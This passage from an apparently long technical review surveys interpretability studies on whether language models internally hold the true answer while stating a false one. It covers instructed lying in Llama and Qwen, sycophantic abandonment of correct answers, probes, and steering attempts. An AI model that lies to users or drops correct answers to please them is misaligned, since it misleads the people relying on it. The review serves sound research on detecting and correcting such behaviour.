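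The model first read the whole prompt normally and stored its keys and values. Wu and Shomali then prevented the question and answer positions from attending to any line that listed contents. These positions could still attend to the swap instruction, which names no item. But the model had processed that instruction after reading the contents, so the instruction's keys and values could contain information about the contents.

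Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B named the right item in at most 6 percent of cases. Wu and Shomali then trained a small adapter that changes the model's computation only at the question and answer positions. The original model still wrote the cache, so training could not add anything to it. With the adapter, the models named the right item in 75 to 100 percent of cases. An adapter given the same training with all the lines visible scored 25 percent or below, so practice on the task does not explain the improvement.

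They used short programs to test what the untrained model does with these entries. One program sets a = 14, b = 18, c = 20 and d = 11, then runs a = b + 1, so the new value of a is 19. They replaced the cached keys and values of the last line with those from a program that had the same four numbers but ended in a = c + 1. Untrained Llama-3.1-8B then gave the second program's answer, 21 in this example, on 64 percent of items, up from 1 percent. When they also hid the line c = 20, that share fell to zero. The model had used the cached entries to find which line to read, and had taken the number from that line.

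The same entries also contain the number. In another test, Wu and Shomali hid all four assignments and inserted entries from a program in which b was 22. The trained readers answered 23 on 47 to 51 percent of items, and the untrained model did so on 12 percent. Wu and Shomali traced both the address and the number to a single token, the "b" in a = b + 1, mainly in layers 12 to 15 of Llama-3.1-8B's 32. In Mistral-7B, both were in layers 14 to 17. With all the lines visible, the untrained Llama model was right 99 percent of the time on a similar task, and overwriting that token's entries in layers 12 to 15 lowered its accuracy by 75 percentage points.

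These experiments concern facts that a model tracks through a text, not lies. The untrained model usually answers correctly when it can see the whole prompt, and the value it leaves unread does not contradict its answer. The experiments show that a cache can contain an answer the model does not retrieve. The cache hypothesis requires this to be possible, but the result is not evidence that the hypothesis holds for false answers.

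A trained reader may also compute an answer instead of looking it up. The token "b" contains the value of b, so the reader must add the 1 itself. In another task, readers trained on the values 10 to 25 were right only 3 to 17 percent of the time when the values were between 30 and 45. Separate tests showed that the failure depended on the answer being outside the trained range, not on the other numbers in the program. A reader that only copied a stored number should have handled new numbers better. Wu and Shomali did not compare adapters of different sizes, so it is unclear how much of the computation the reader does.

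However, the information was specific to the tokens that described the change. The reader's accuracy remained close to chance for variables that the operation did not mention. It was only 5.5 percent when the reader used a comment line after the operation, even though that line could attend to more of the prompt.

Those tokens can also preserve a fact that is no longer true. In one set of stories, a line says that someone moved an apple to a green box, and the question asks where the apple was at the beginning. When only the cached entries for the move were available, untrained Llama-3.1-8B answered 4 percent of questions correctly, while the trained readers answered 97 to 100 percent correctly.

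### Correct options before a letter is chosen

Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, looked for a record of the right answer at the line break after each option in multiple-choice prompts, using Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They trained linear probes on school science questions to predict, from the residual stream at each line break, whether the preceding option was correct. The probes worked well from the middle layers on. Without retraining, they also ranked every option correctly in a simple task about colours, from layer 12 of 28 in Llama and layer 20 of 36 in Qwen.

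Other probes could already predict which of the four options would win from the middle layers at the line break after the last option. When Wong and colleagues reassigned the letters but kept the options in the same order, these probes still identified the position of the right option but not its new letter. The letter became readable only in late layers near the end of the prompt, just before the answer. The models thus seem to represent which content is correct before which letter to write.

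Wong and colleagues also used activation patching. They created pairs of prompts that swapped either the letters or the contents of two options, then copied the residual stream at the options' line breaks from one prompt to the other. Copying the whole vector between options with the same text recovered 70 to 102 percent of the difference in the answer's logit. Changing the vector only along the probe's correctness direction, between options with the same letter, recovered 75 to 87 percent in Llama and 38 to 45 percent in Qwen. The line breaks can affect the answer only through their keys and values, so later positions must read something from the cache there.

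The record of the overall winner had much less influence. Patching the directions that the four-way probe used had almost no effect at the end of the options, and had a large effect only at the opening bracket just before the answer letter. The probe can read the winner soon after the last option, but there is no evidence that the model uses it there in the form the probe found.

The experiments also used questions that models of this size mostly answer correctly. The right option was therefore usually the one the model was going to choose, and a probe could have detected either. In the colour task, the question itself contained the right word.

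A result from Wu and Shomali suggests that models normally read information of this kind. They gave Llama-3.1-8B questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, and hid the question from the answering positions but left the options visible. Accuracy fell only from 63.8 to 59.9 percent, compared with 34.6 percent when the model had never seen the question. The cached entries for the options must therefore contain much about how the options relate to the question, and in this case the model needs no further training to use it.

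For sycophancy, the order of the prompt matters because a transformer of this kind computes the keys and values at each token only from that token and the ones before it. If a user gives a wrong opinion after the options, the options' cached entries are the same as they would have been without the opinion, apart from rounding. Any information in those entries that marks helium as correct would still be there when the model writes "hydrogen", so the wrong answer must come from what later positions retrieve from the entries or how they use it. A user who replies "Are you sure?" can't alter the earlier entries either. But if the opinion comes before the question, as in the prompts that Wang and colleagues used, it can change the options' entries too.

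### Between an instruction to lie and the lie

Chat models insert a few fixed tokens between the user's question and the reply. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, these include a marker that ends the user's turn and a header containing the word "assistant". Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) found in *Can LLMs Lie?* that these template tokens matter much more for instructed lies than for truthful answers. In a typical prompt, they told the model to answer in one word and deceive the user, then asked for the capital of Australia.

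Huan and colleagues set the outputs of feed-forward blocks at the template tokens to zero, five layers at a time, and scored the answers on a ten-point scale from true to convincingly false. Across 200 prompts, zeroing these outputs in layers 1 to 15 greatly reduced lying, and the model often told the truth instead. The same change had little effect on prompts that asked for the truth, as did removing attention outputs at those tokens.

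The effect on lying was largest around layer 2, where the comparison with truthful answers is least clear because their scores also dropped. Huan and colleagues attribute the drop to the model wording the truth in a way that their automatic scoring did not recognise.

They next cut particular attention links. Lying depended on the template tokens attending to the subject of the question, "Australia", around layer 10, and to the instruction to lie around layers 11 and 12. Removing all attention output at the last position disrupted lying most around layer 13. Huan and colleagues conclude that the template tokens combine the subject with the instruction, and that the last position then reads the result. However, removing all attention output at the last position also stops it from reading the question directly. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they blocked only the last position's attention to the template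 tokens, and this again disrupted lying. The important layers in that model were somewhat later, from 13 to 23.

A few attention heads had most of the effect on whether Llama lied, including head 23 in layer 13 and head 8 in layer 15. Huan and colleagues chose heads one at a time by how much zeroing them reduced lying. They used questions on which the model's probability of a wrong answer was below 0.1 normally and above 0.9 when it was told to lie. After they zeroed 12 of the 1,024 heads, the model was wrong about as rarely when told to lie as when it tried to be accurate. This shows that few heads are needed to produce the lie, but not which tokens' cached entries those heads read.

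The logit lens gives some indication of what the template tokens contain. In this example, the late layers predicted "Canberra" with high confidence at the question mark, just before the template tokens, even though the instruction to lie came earlier in the prompt. At one of the template tokens, the lens showed several possible lies, including "Sydney" and "Perth", with less confidence. At the last position, the model settled on "Melbourne". Models prompted to tell the truth also produce early versions of their answer at such tokens, so these predictions are not unique to lying.

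The last position cannot be reading the visible "Canberra" around layer 13, because it appears only in late layers. The middle layers at the question mark might already contain the truth in a form that the logit lens does not show, and the template tokens might contain both the truth and the lie. Huan and colleagues did not train probes to test either possibility. The model's return to the truth after an ablation doesn't show that either is true, because without the instruction's influence the model could look up the capital afresh.

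These tokens may also matter more for lying because the model has to combine the question with an instruction, something other tasks can also require. To answer truthfully, it needs only the question, which the last position can read directly. A better comparison would use truthful prompts with an equally demanding extra instruction, such as to name the capital in another language.

### Truth signals that depend on the question

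Honest errors provide evidence about what a truth probe's reading depends on. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) used probes to judge whether models' own answers were correct. The probes mainly read the residual stream at the important words of the answer, such as "Columbia" in an answer to a question about the capital of South Carolina.

The researchers then blocked all later tokens from attending to the key words of the question, "capital" and "South Carolina", in every layer up to the one the probe reads. The probe's verdict changed on some answers, which suggests that its signal depended on information retrieved from the question. On other answers the verdict stayed the same, and it usually did so even when the model processed the answer without the question. This pattern appeared in 12 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The verdicts that depended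 on the question tended to concern well-known subjects, and the models answered those questions more accurately.

Luo and colleagues defined the two groups by whether the verdict changed, so a difference between them in this experiment partly results from that definition. A separate test gives better support, because verdicts changed much more often in the question-dependent group than in the other group when the subject of the question was replaced with one from another question.

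This shows that a truth signal at the answer can depend on cached entries from the question, but those entries need not encode whether the answer is correct. Judging whether "Columbia" is right requires knowing which state the question was about. The model may retrieve only the state from the cache and assess the answer at the answer's own position.

### Content that exists only in the cache

A direct way to test whether cached content can affect the output is to add something to the cache that is not in the text. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, which has 64 layers. They fixed the wording of a user's message and the model's reply in advance. While the model processed these tokens, they added a vector for a concept, such as bread or death, to the residual stream in layers 21 to 42. They then removed the vector,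 which left its effects only in the cached keys and values from that first exchange, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought.

When the prompt gave only a plain explanation of the experiment, the probability of "yes" was 0.3 percent after an injection and 0.2 percent without one. The researchers then added a document that described how a model could access its earlier states and cited evidence that some models can. With the document added, the probability was 39.9 percent after an injection and 0.8 percent without one.

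A general bias towards "yes" does not explain the increase. Answers to obvious questions, such as whether people can breathe underwater without equipment, hardly changed, and random noise of the same strength had almost no effect. However, the probability of "yes" shifted by up to 25.8 percentage points on confusing questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, so injection may also affect answers the model is unsure of.

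The model could also partly identify the concept. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave it a numbered list of nine concepts and measured how much information its choice gave about which one they had injected. Always choosing correctly would give log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. The document raised the result from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, and the best of 24 versions of the prompt reached 1.66. Even with that version, the model never identified cats or bread.

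When the model answers "no" after an injection, its answer contradicts information in its cache, but in this experiment the last position retrieves that information. In the logit lens, runs with and without an injection differed from about layer 48. The difference was greatest in layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" approached 100 percent after an injection, and it fell sharply in the last two or three layers. Under the cache hypothesis, the failure would occur earlier, at retrieval. The results fit better with a signal that reaches the last position and then weakens before the output.

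The result shows that cached content can reach the output without appearing in any token, and that the prompt strongly affects whether it does. It doesn't show that models treat their own knowledge the same way, because the researchers added a strong artificial signal for a concept rather than using a fact the model had worked out. The helpful document had the opposite effect on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, where accuracy at distinguishing the two kinds of run fell from 75.2 to 37.9 percent.

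### The missing probe

No published study appears to have trained a probe on cached keys and values to recover the true answer while a model gives a false one. A classifier that detects deception from the cache would not fill this gap, because it could succeed by recognising an instruction to deceive without recovering the true answer.

The closest method is in *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026), which compares probes on cached keys and values with matched probes on hidden states. Both sets of probes classified whether a later record swapped the roles in an earlier one or confirmed them. Across eight models, the cache probes had AUROCs between 0.508 and 0.862, and the hidden-state probes between 0.492 and 0.782. A layer's keys and values contain no information beyond what is in its residual stream and the token's position, so any advantage for the cache probes probably comes from the choice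 of layers and heads, or from how easily the probes could learn. The task also doesn't involve judging whether the model's answer is true.

*Look Clearly Before Answering* (2026) compares cached keys for right and wrong answers in models that describe images. When a model described something that was not in the picture, the correlation between the image keys and their position in the sequence was 1.62 times as strong as for faithful answers. This may help explain why the model retrieves the wrong part of an image, but it doesn't show whether the cache held the correct description.

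A probe at the last position may also miss a judgement about earlier text. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) finds that truth probes transfer well between short conversations that end in a lie, but poorly to longer ones in which the lie comes earlier. Adding the same phrase to the end of every conversation greatly improves transfer to the longer conversations. The phrase may cause the model to copy a judgement of the earlier statement to the last position, or it may just make the last position more similar across conversations.

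The method of Wu and Shomali could test the cache hypothesis more directly. An experimenter could store the cache from runs in which a model answers falsely, then train one probe on the entries at the ends of the options and another on the last position. Both probes would then be tested on new questions. If only the first probe found the right option, whichever option the user favoured, the truth would be in the cache but not easily readable where the answer begins. The experimenter could then replace the entries for the right option with entries from a run in which a different option was correct. If the false answer stayed the same, the model was probably not using the information the first probe found, even if that probe was perfectly accurate.

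## Whether changing the internal truth signal changes the answer

If a model uses an internal truth signal to choose its answers, changing the signal should change the answers. Marks and Tegmark flipped a model's verdicts by changing such a signal, but that model's task was to judge statements correctly. A more direct test is to shift the signal towards truth in a model that is giving false answers and see whether the answers improve.

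### Inference-time intervention

*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) ran this test on LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, using TruthfulQA's questions about misconceptions. The researchers combined each question with true and false answers to make 5,918 question-answer pairs, and recorded the output of every attention head at the last token. They trained a linear probe on each head to separate true answers from false ones. Many probes did no better than chance, but the best was 83.3 percent accurate.

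While the model wrote its own answers, they shifted the outputs of the heads with the most accurate probes:

new output = output + α · σ · θ

Here θ is a direction of length 1, σ is the standard deviation of that head's activations along it, and α is the strength of the shift. They chose 48 heads and an α of 15 to 20, and repeated the shift at every new token. Taking θ from the difference between the average activations for true and false answers worked better than taking it from the probe's weights.

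The score for the answers was truthfulness multiplied by informativeness, so a model could not do well by always writing "I have no comment". The shift raised LLaMA-7B's score from 30.5 to 42.3 percent, while shifts in random directions gave 31.2 percent. In Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, the shift doubled the score from 32.5 to 65.1 percent.

The direction clearly matters, but the gain was much smaller when the model only had to rank ready-made answers by probability. LLaMA-7B's accuracy on that task rose from 25.7 to 28.8 percent, and it barely changed when the experiment used fewer training questions. The shift may therefore have changed the kind of answer the model writes more than it raised the probability of true answers relative to false ones. Stronger shifts also produced more "no comment" replies. Still, the same directions raised accuracy on MMLU from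 35.7 to 40.2 percent without further training.

Li and colleagues also trained a second probe on the best head, with its direction constrained to be at right angles to the first. The second probe still beat chance, so they conclude that truth occupies several directions. The second direction might also reflect the style of true answers. Either way, removing one truth direction doesn't guarantee that the information is gone.

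### How reading and steering can come apart

In the earlier two-number model, with state (t, a), a probe on t perfectly separates true statements (+1) from false ones (−1), but the logits for "yes" and "no" are a and −a. If a is −0.5, changing t from −1 to +1 leaves the probability of "no" at 0.73.

In the same model, a steering vector can change the answer without being the direction that stores the model's knowledge. The diagonal direction v = (0.71, 0.71) also separates the statements, with scores of about 0.35 for true ones and −1.06 for false ones, because of its first number. A push of length 1.41 along v adds 1 to both of the model's numbers. This raises the second number, a, to 0.5, so the model says "yes" with a probability of 0.73 whether the statement is true or false.

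*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that activation patching can produce the same illusion. Suppose an experimenter copies only the component along v from a true statement into a false one. The state changes from (−1, −0.5) to (0, 0.5), and the answer flips. Copying the whole state gives (1, −0.5), which leaves the answer unchanged. Makelov and colleagues found a real case in a feed-forward block, where a trained direction seemed to encode the position of a name even though the block hardly contributed to the task. They argue that patches to the residual stream are less prone to this illusion.

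In real models, a steering vector's effect depends partly on whether it points towards the answer tokens. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) tested five kinds of simple completion, such as arithmetic and capital cities, on Gemma-2-2B. At layer 15 of 26, a small neural network could recover the right next token for more than 70 percent of prompts of each kind, but the logit lens recovered none and steering had no effect. Steering worked only in later layers, where the logit lens had begun to recover the answers. Across 24 other concepts, the logit lens's best accuracy predicted how well steering worked, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models.

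However, some vectors work even though the logit lens finds no answer. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports that adding a vector for the task "name this country's capital" made a base Llama model give the right answer 88.0 percent of the time, while the logit lens found that answer 5.6 percent of the time. These vectors act as instructions that later layers carry out, so one can make a model write "Canberra" without containing anything about Canberra.

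### Steering against sycophancy

*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) compared probes and steering in three parts of Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each model answered a TruthfulQA question, the user replied "I don't think that's right, are you sure?", and the model answered again. The probes predicted whether the model would give up a correct answer, not which answer was correct.

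In Gemma, probe accuracy reached 99.6 percent on the residual stream and 97.3 percent on the feed-forward outputs. Only a small group of attention heads in the middle layers gave accurate probes. Some of this accuracy may come from wording, since the labelled examples include the second reply, which often starts with an apology when the model gives in.

Genadi and colleagues then steered each part away from sycophancy. The table gives the percentage of initially correct answers that the model abandoned.

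| Change to the model | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 51.7 |
| Attention heads, probe direction | 34.4 | 25.0 |
| Feed-forward outputs, probe direction | 43.9 | 44.4 |
| Residual stream, probe direction | 41.2 | 44.2 |
| Attention heads, random direction | 45.1 | 42.7 |
| Feed-forward outputs, random direction | 42.6 | 44.7 |
| Prompt asking for truthfulness | 40.7 | 37.5 |

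The most accurate probe in Gemma came from the residual stream, but steering along its direction did not help. In Llama, steering the residual stream helped about as much as pushing the heads or feed-forward outputs in a random direction. Steering the heads along the probe directions beat random pushes by 10.7 points in Gemma and 17.7 in Llama. The advantage was less consistent on other benchmarks. On MMLU, for example, the prompt alone worked slightly better for Llama.

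This doesn't show that the signal is in the heads instead of the residual stream. A head adds its output to the residual stream, and Li and colleagues point out that shifting any number of heads amounts to adding one fixed vector per layer. Steering many heads therefore steers the residual stream in several layers. Genadi and colleagues steered the residual stream in individual layers, so the result of the comparison may depend more on the choice of vectors than on the location.

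They also compared their directions with truth directions found using Li and colleagues' method. In Gemma, steering towards truth raised the accuracy of both the first and second answers but did not change how often the model gave in. Steering against sycophancy made it give in less often, with little effect on accuracy. This fits Pandey's finding that removing shared heads from another Gemma model changed its deference but not its accuracy.

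### Which blocks write the signal

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) examined how 14 small models build a truth signal. Vicidomini gave the models pairs of statements such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet." He read the residual stream at the full stop, which is the same token in both, and took the main direction along which the two vectors differed. Each layer's update then splits exactly into what attention adds and what the feed-forward block adds.

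Attention pushed true and false statements further apart along this direction, while the feed-forward blocks pushed them back together. At or just before the depth where truth was most readable in Llama-3.2-3B, the attention output separated the two groups by 1.63 standard deviations in the expected direction, and the feed-forward output separated them by 1.43 in the opposite direction. Among the twelve models that use the same feed-forward weights for every token, those for which Vicidomini gives figures show this pattern wherever the truth direction is clear. The other two models send each token to a few specialised sub-networks, and in one of them the feed-forward block pushed true and false statements apart at one depth, as attention did.

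In an earlier, misleading version of the measurement, the feed-forward blocks appeared to push towards the truth at the most readable layer and away from it one layer later. Vicidomini had fitted the direction to a state that already included the feed-forward block's output, which pulled the direction towards that output. Fitting the direction to the state just before the block adds its output removed the apparent push towards the truth.

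Vicidomini also intervened in the layers after the peak. Zeroing the feed-forward outputs in three consecutive layers made truth more readable in all nine models tested, raising AUROC from 0.551 to 0.744 in Llama-3.2-1B. Removing only the part of a feed-forward output along the truth direction raised AUROC in 17 of 18 tests, but by only 0.014 on average. Removing a random direction changed almost nothing. The feed-forward outputs do oppose the truth direction, but this explains little of the decline in readability.

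In three models, removing the *rest* of the feed-forward output at one layer made truth less readable in later layers, by 0.021 to 0.033. Those layers must convert some of that output back into a truth signal, so the feed-forward blocks may be rewriting the information in another form more than erasing it.

All of these tests measure how well a direction separates true from false statements in the prompt. The models did not have to answer anything, so the tests do not show whether writing against the truth direction causes a false answer.

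### Triage errors that steering left in place

The most direct negative result comes from medicine. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) had models classify whether a patient's message or case note needed urgent action. A physician wrote half of the 400 cases for the study, and the other half were real messages from patients in Medicaid, a US public insurance scheme. Physicians judged 144 of the cases hazardous.

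Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct detected 65 of the hazards, or 45 percent. Steerling-8B, a model that passes information through 33,732 named concepts, detected 51 of them. Yet a linear probe on Qwen's layer 23 activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982.

Basu and colleagues tried four ways to correct the missed hazards:

- In Steerling, they changed the 20 concepts most associated with each type of hazard. Of the fixed settings they tried, zero worked best.
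- In Qwen, they trained a sparse autoencoder at layer 14 and found 3,695 features associated with hazards. They set the top 20 to their average level in the hazards that Qwen had caught, and then to twice that level.
- They used the logit lens to choose layer 22. There they added a vector that pointed from the average activation for missed hazards to the average for caught ones.
- They did the same at layer 23, which they chose because the probe was most accurate there.

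| Method | Missed hazards fixed | Caught hazards lost | Random control (fixed, lost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | 26, 29 |
| Qwen features, either level | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0, 0 |
| Layer-22 vector, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | none given |
| Layer-22 vector, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | none given |
| Layer-23 vector, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 7, 7 |
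| Layer-23 vector, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | not completed |

In Steerling, changing the relevant concepts did no better than changing random ones, though these figures cover only the physician-written cases. In Qwen, both vectors gave a net gain at high strength. At strength 5, the layer-23 vector had a net gain of 10 cases, while a random vector had a net loss of 6, so the layer-23 vector's direction probably mattered. But the best setting left 60 of the 79 missed hazards uncorrected.

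### Unused signal, crude intervention or misled probe

Basu and colleagues conclude that the model has near-perfect knowledge that these methods can't turn into correct answers. They report a gap of 53 percentage points between knowledge and behaviour, but they calculate it by subtracting the share of hazards caught from an AUROC. The probe is right on 96 percent of all cases and the model on 70 percent, so the gap in accuracy is 26 points.

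The researchers also counted some correct replies as errors. They had searched for phrases such as "call your doctor", which missed replies such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A better search raised the measured share of hazards caught from 45 to 73 percent and reduced the misses from 79 to 39. The researchers note that the flaw applied equally with and without steering. However, they had also used the original scores to compute the steering vectors, so the vectors may partly encode how the model phrases its advice.

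There is good reason to think that the probe was at least partly misled. Its AUROC was already 0.96 at layer 0, where the model has done little more than identify the words. It also read an average over all the input tokens, which makes vocabulary easy to detect. The physician-written half contained 132 of the 144 hazards but only 68 of the 256 harmless cases. A classifier that could only tell the two halves apart would have an AUROC of

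0.917 · 0.734 + ½ · (0.917 · 0.266 + 0.083 · 0.734) = 0.83

The first term covers pairs where the hazard comes from the physician and the harmless case from a patient. The second gives half credit for pairs from the same source. The probe scored above 0.83, so it must have detected more than the source. But words such as drug names could explain the difference, without any judgement of urgency.

The interventions were also poorly matched to the probe. The probe separated hazardous from harmless cases using all the input tokens, while the vectors pointed from missed hazards to caught ones and were added only at the last token. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.50 at layer 23. If the model records the hazard at an earlier token and fails to retrieve it at the last one, adding a fixed vector at the last token can't supply the missing information.

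Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change to the sparse autoencoder's features. Changing random features had no effect either, so the change may have been too small to alter any verdict. A positive control, using features already known to change the output, would help decide between these explanations.

The experiment leaves open whether Qwen uses the signal, because none of the methods removed the direction the probe found. It is good evidence that these fixed interventions correct errors poorly, but much weaker evidence that the model has near-perfect knowledge that it does not use.

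### Steering that was strong enough and still failed

*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) used better controls. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered medical exam questions after reasoning in writing. Liu studied its wrong answers to questions that it usually got right, in at least six of ten attempts. A probe at layer 17 distinguished these errors from correct attempts with 81.5 percent accuracy.

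None of 29 steering set-ups reliably improved accuracy on 1,273 test questions. Steering along the direction that separates correct attempts from errors in general lowered accuracy by 12.1 percentage points. The steering was strong enough to change 38 to 56 percent of the answers in the three conditions that Liu examined more closely, and a typical steering vector was about 17 percent as long as the residual stream vector. The same code also successfully steered refusals.

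Weak steering is harder to rule out as an explanation for other null results. Jayabahu steered along a direction that perfectly separated the two values of the true bit, and lying to rivals did not consistently increase or decrease with steering strength. But the strongest push in that series was at most 8.6 percent of the residual stream's typical length.

Liu also removed the error direction at layer 16. Accuracy fell by 3.6 points, whereas removing ten random directions raised it by 0.3 points on average, so the model seems to use something along the error direction. Liu suggests that the error signal shares directions with computations the model needs, which would explain why pushing along the error direction does as much harm as good. The direction could equally be a necessary part of correct reasoning.

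Timing may also matter. When Liu used a probe at the end of the prompt to distinguish these errors from other kinds, it was right only 54.4 percent of the time, where chance is 50. Most of the signal appears during the reasoning, which may be too late to prevent the mistake. A small trained network that adjusted each state separately raised accuracy by 2.8 points, fixing 140 answers and breaking 104, so the use of fixed vectors is part of the problem.

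Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also encodes whether a question has an answer, but its refusals hardly follow that signal. On a set of 3,369 questions, a linear probe at layer 15 separates answerable from unanswerable ones with a balanced accuracy of 97.4 percent. Yet the model declines to answer only 24.4 percent of the unanswerable questions, compared with 27.4 percent of the answerable ones.

A weak signal doesn't explain why the model answers some unanswerable questions, because those questions lie slightly further towards the "unanswerable" end than the ones it declines. The probe might be picking up style rather than answerability. The answerable questions come from existing quiz benchmarks and the unanswerable ones were added separately, so the two groups may differ in style. These results are also observational.

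### Tests for a store that the model uses

In the helium question, the candidate store might be a direction at the last position or the cached values at the end of option D. Removing it in the run without the user's opinion should lower helium's logit relative to the other options. In the misled run, the written answer is already wrong, so the removal may not change it. But if the store still has some influence, helium's logit should fall relative to the two wrong options the user didn't suggest. Removing random components of the same size should have less effect.

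If removing the truth signal doesn't change the stated answer, the model may still have a second copy of the information. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that removing a direction for the output language sometimes had a strong effect but did not completely erase the language's identity. Experimenters should therefore train a new probe after the removal to check whether the information is still readable elsewhere.

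Replacing the component is a more specific test. The experimenter takes the candidate component from another question where the user also suggests (B) but the right option is (C). If the component encodes which option is right, inserting it into the misled helium run should raise the logit of (C), not just lower that of (B). A component from a question whose right option is (D), as in the helium question, should change little. The experimenter also inserts the components into the run without an opinion. If they have an effect there but not in the misled run, that would suggest that the model normally uses the stored information but bypasses it when it agrees with the user.

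Another control is to copy the whole state at the same place. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that the effects of copying perpendicular parts of a state add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of copying all of it. In the two-number example, copying the part along v changes the difference between the logits by +2, copying the other part changes it by −2, and copying the whole state leaves it unchanged.

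Training a direction to have a large effect on the answer tends to find parts like v. On film reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, one such direction moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training objective, to target the effect the network itself produces. A trained direction that moves the answer further than replacing the whole state is therefore not stronger evidence that the model stores the information there.

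The intervention must also leave other behaviour intact. In sycophancy tests, the experimenter should include unrelated questions and cases where the user's suggestion is correct, and count the answers that the change breaks as well as those it fixes. Harmless cases are just as important in triage tests, because a vector that makes a model recommend a doctor more often will catch more hazards but also raise more false alarms, whether or not it is related to the model's knowledge of the patient.
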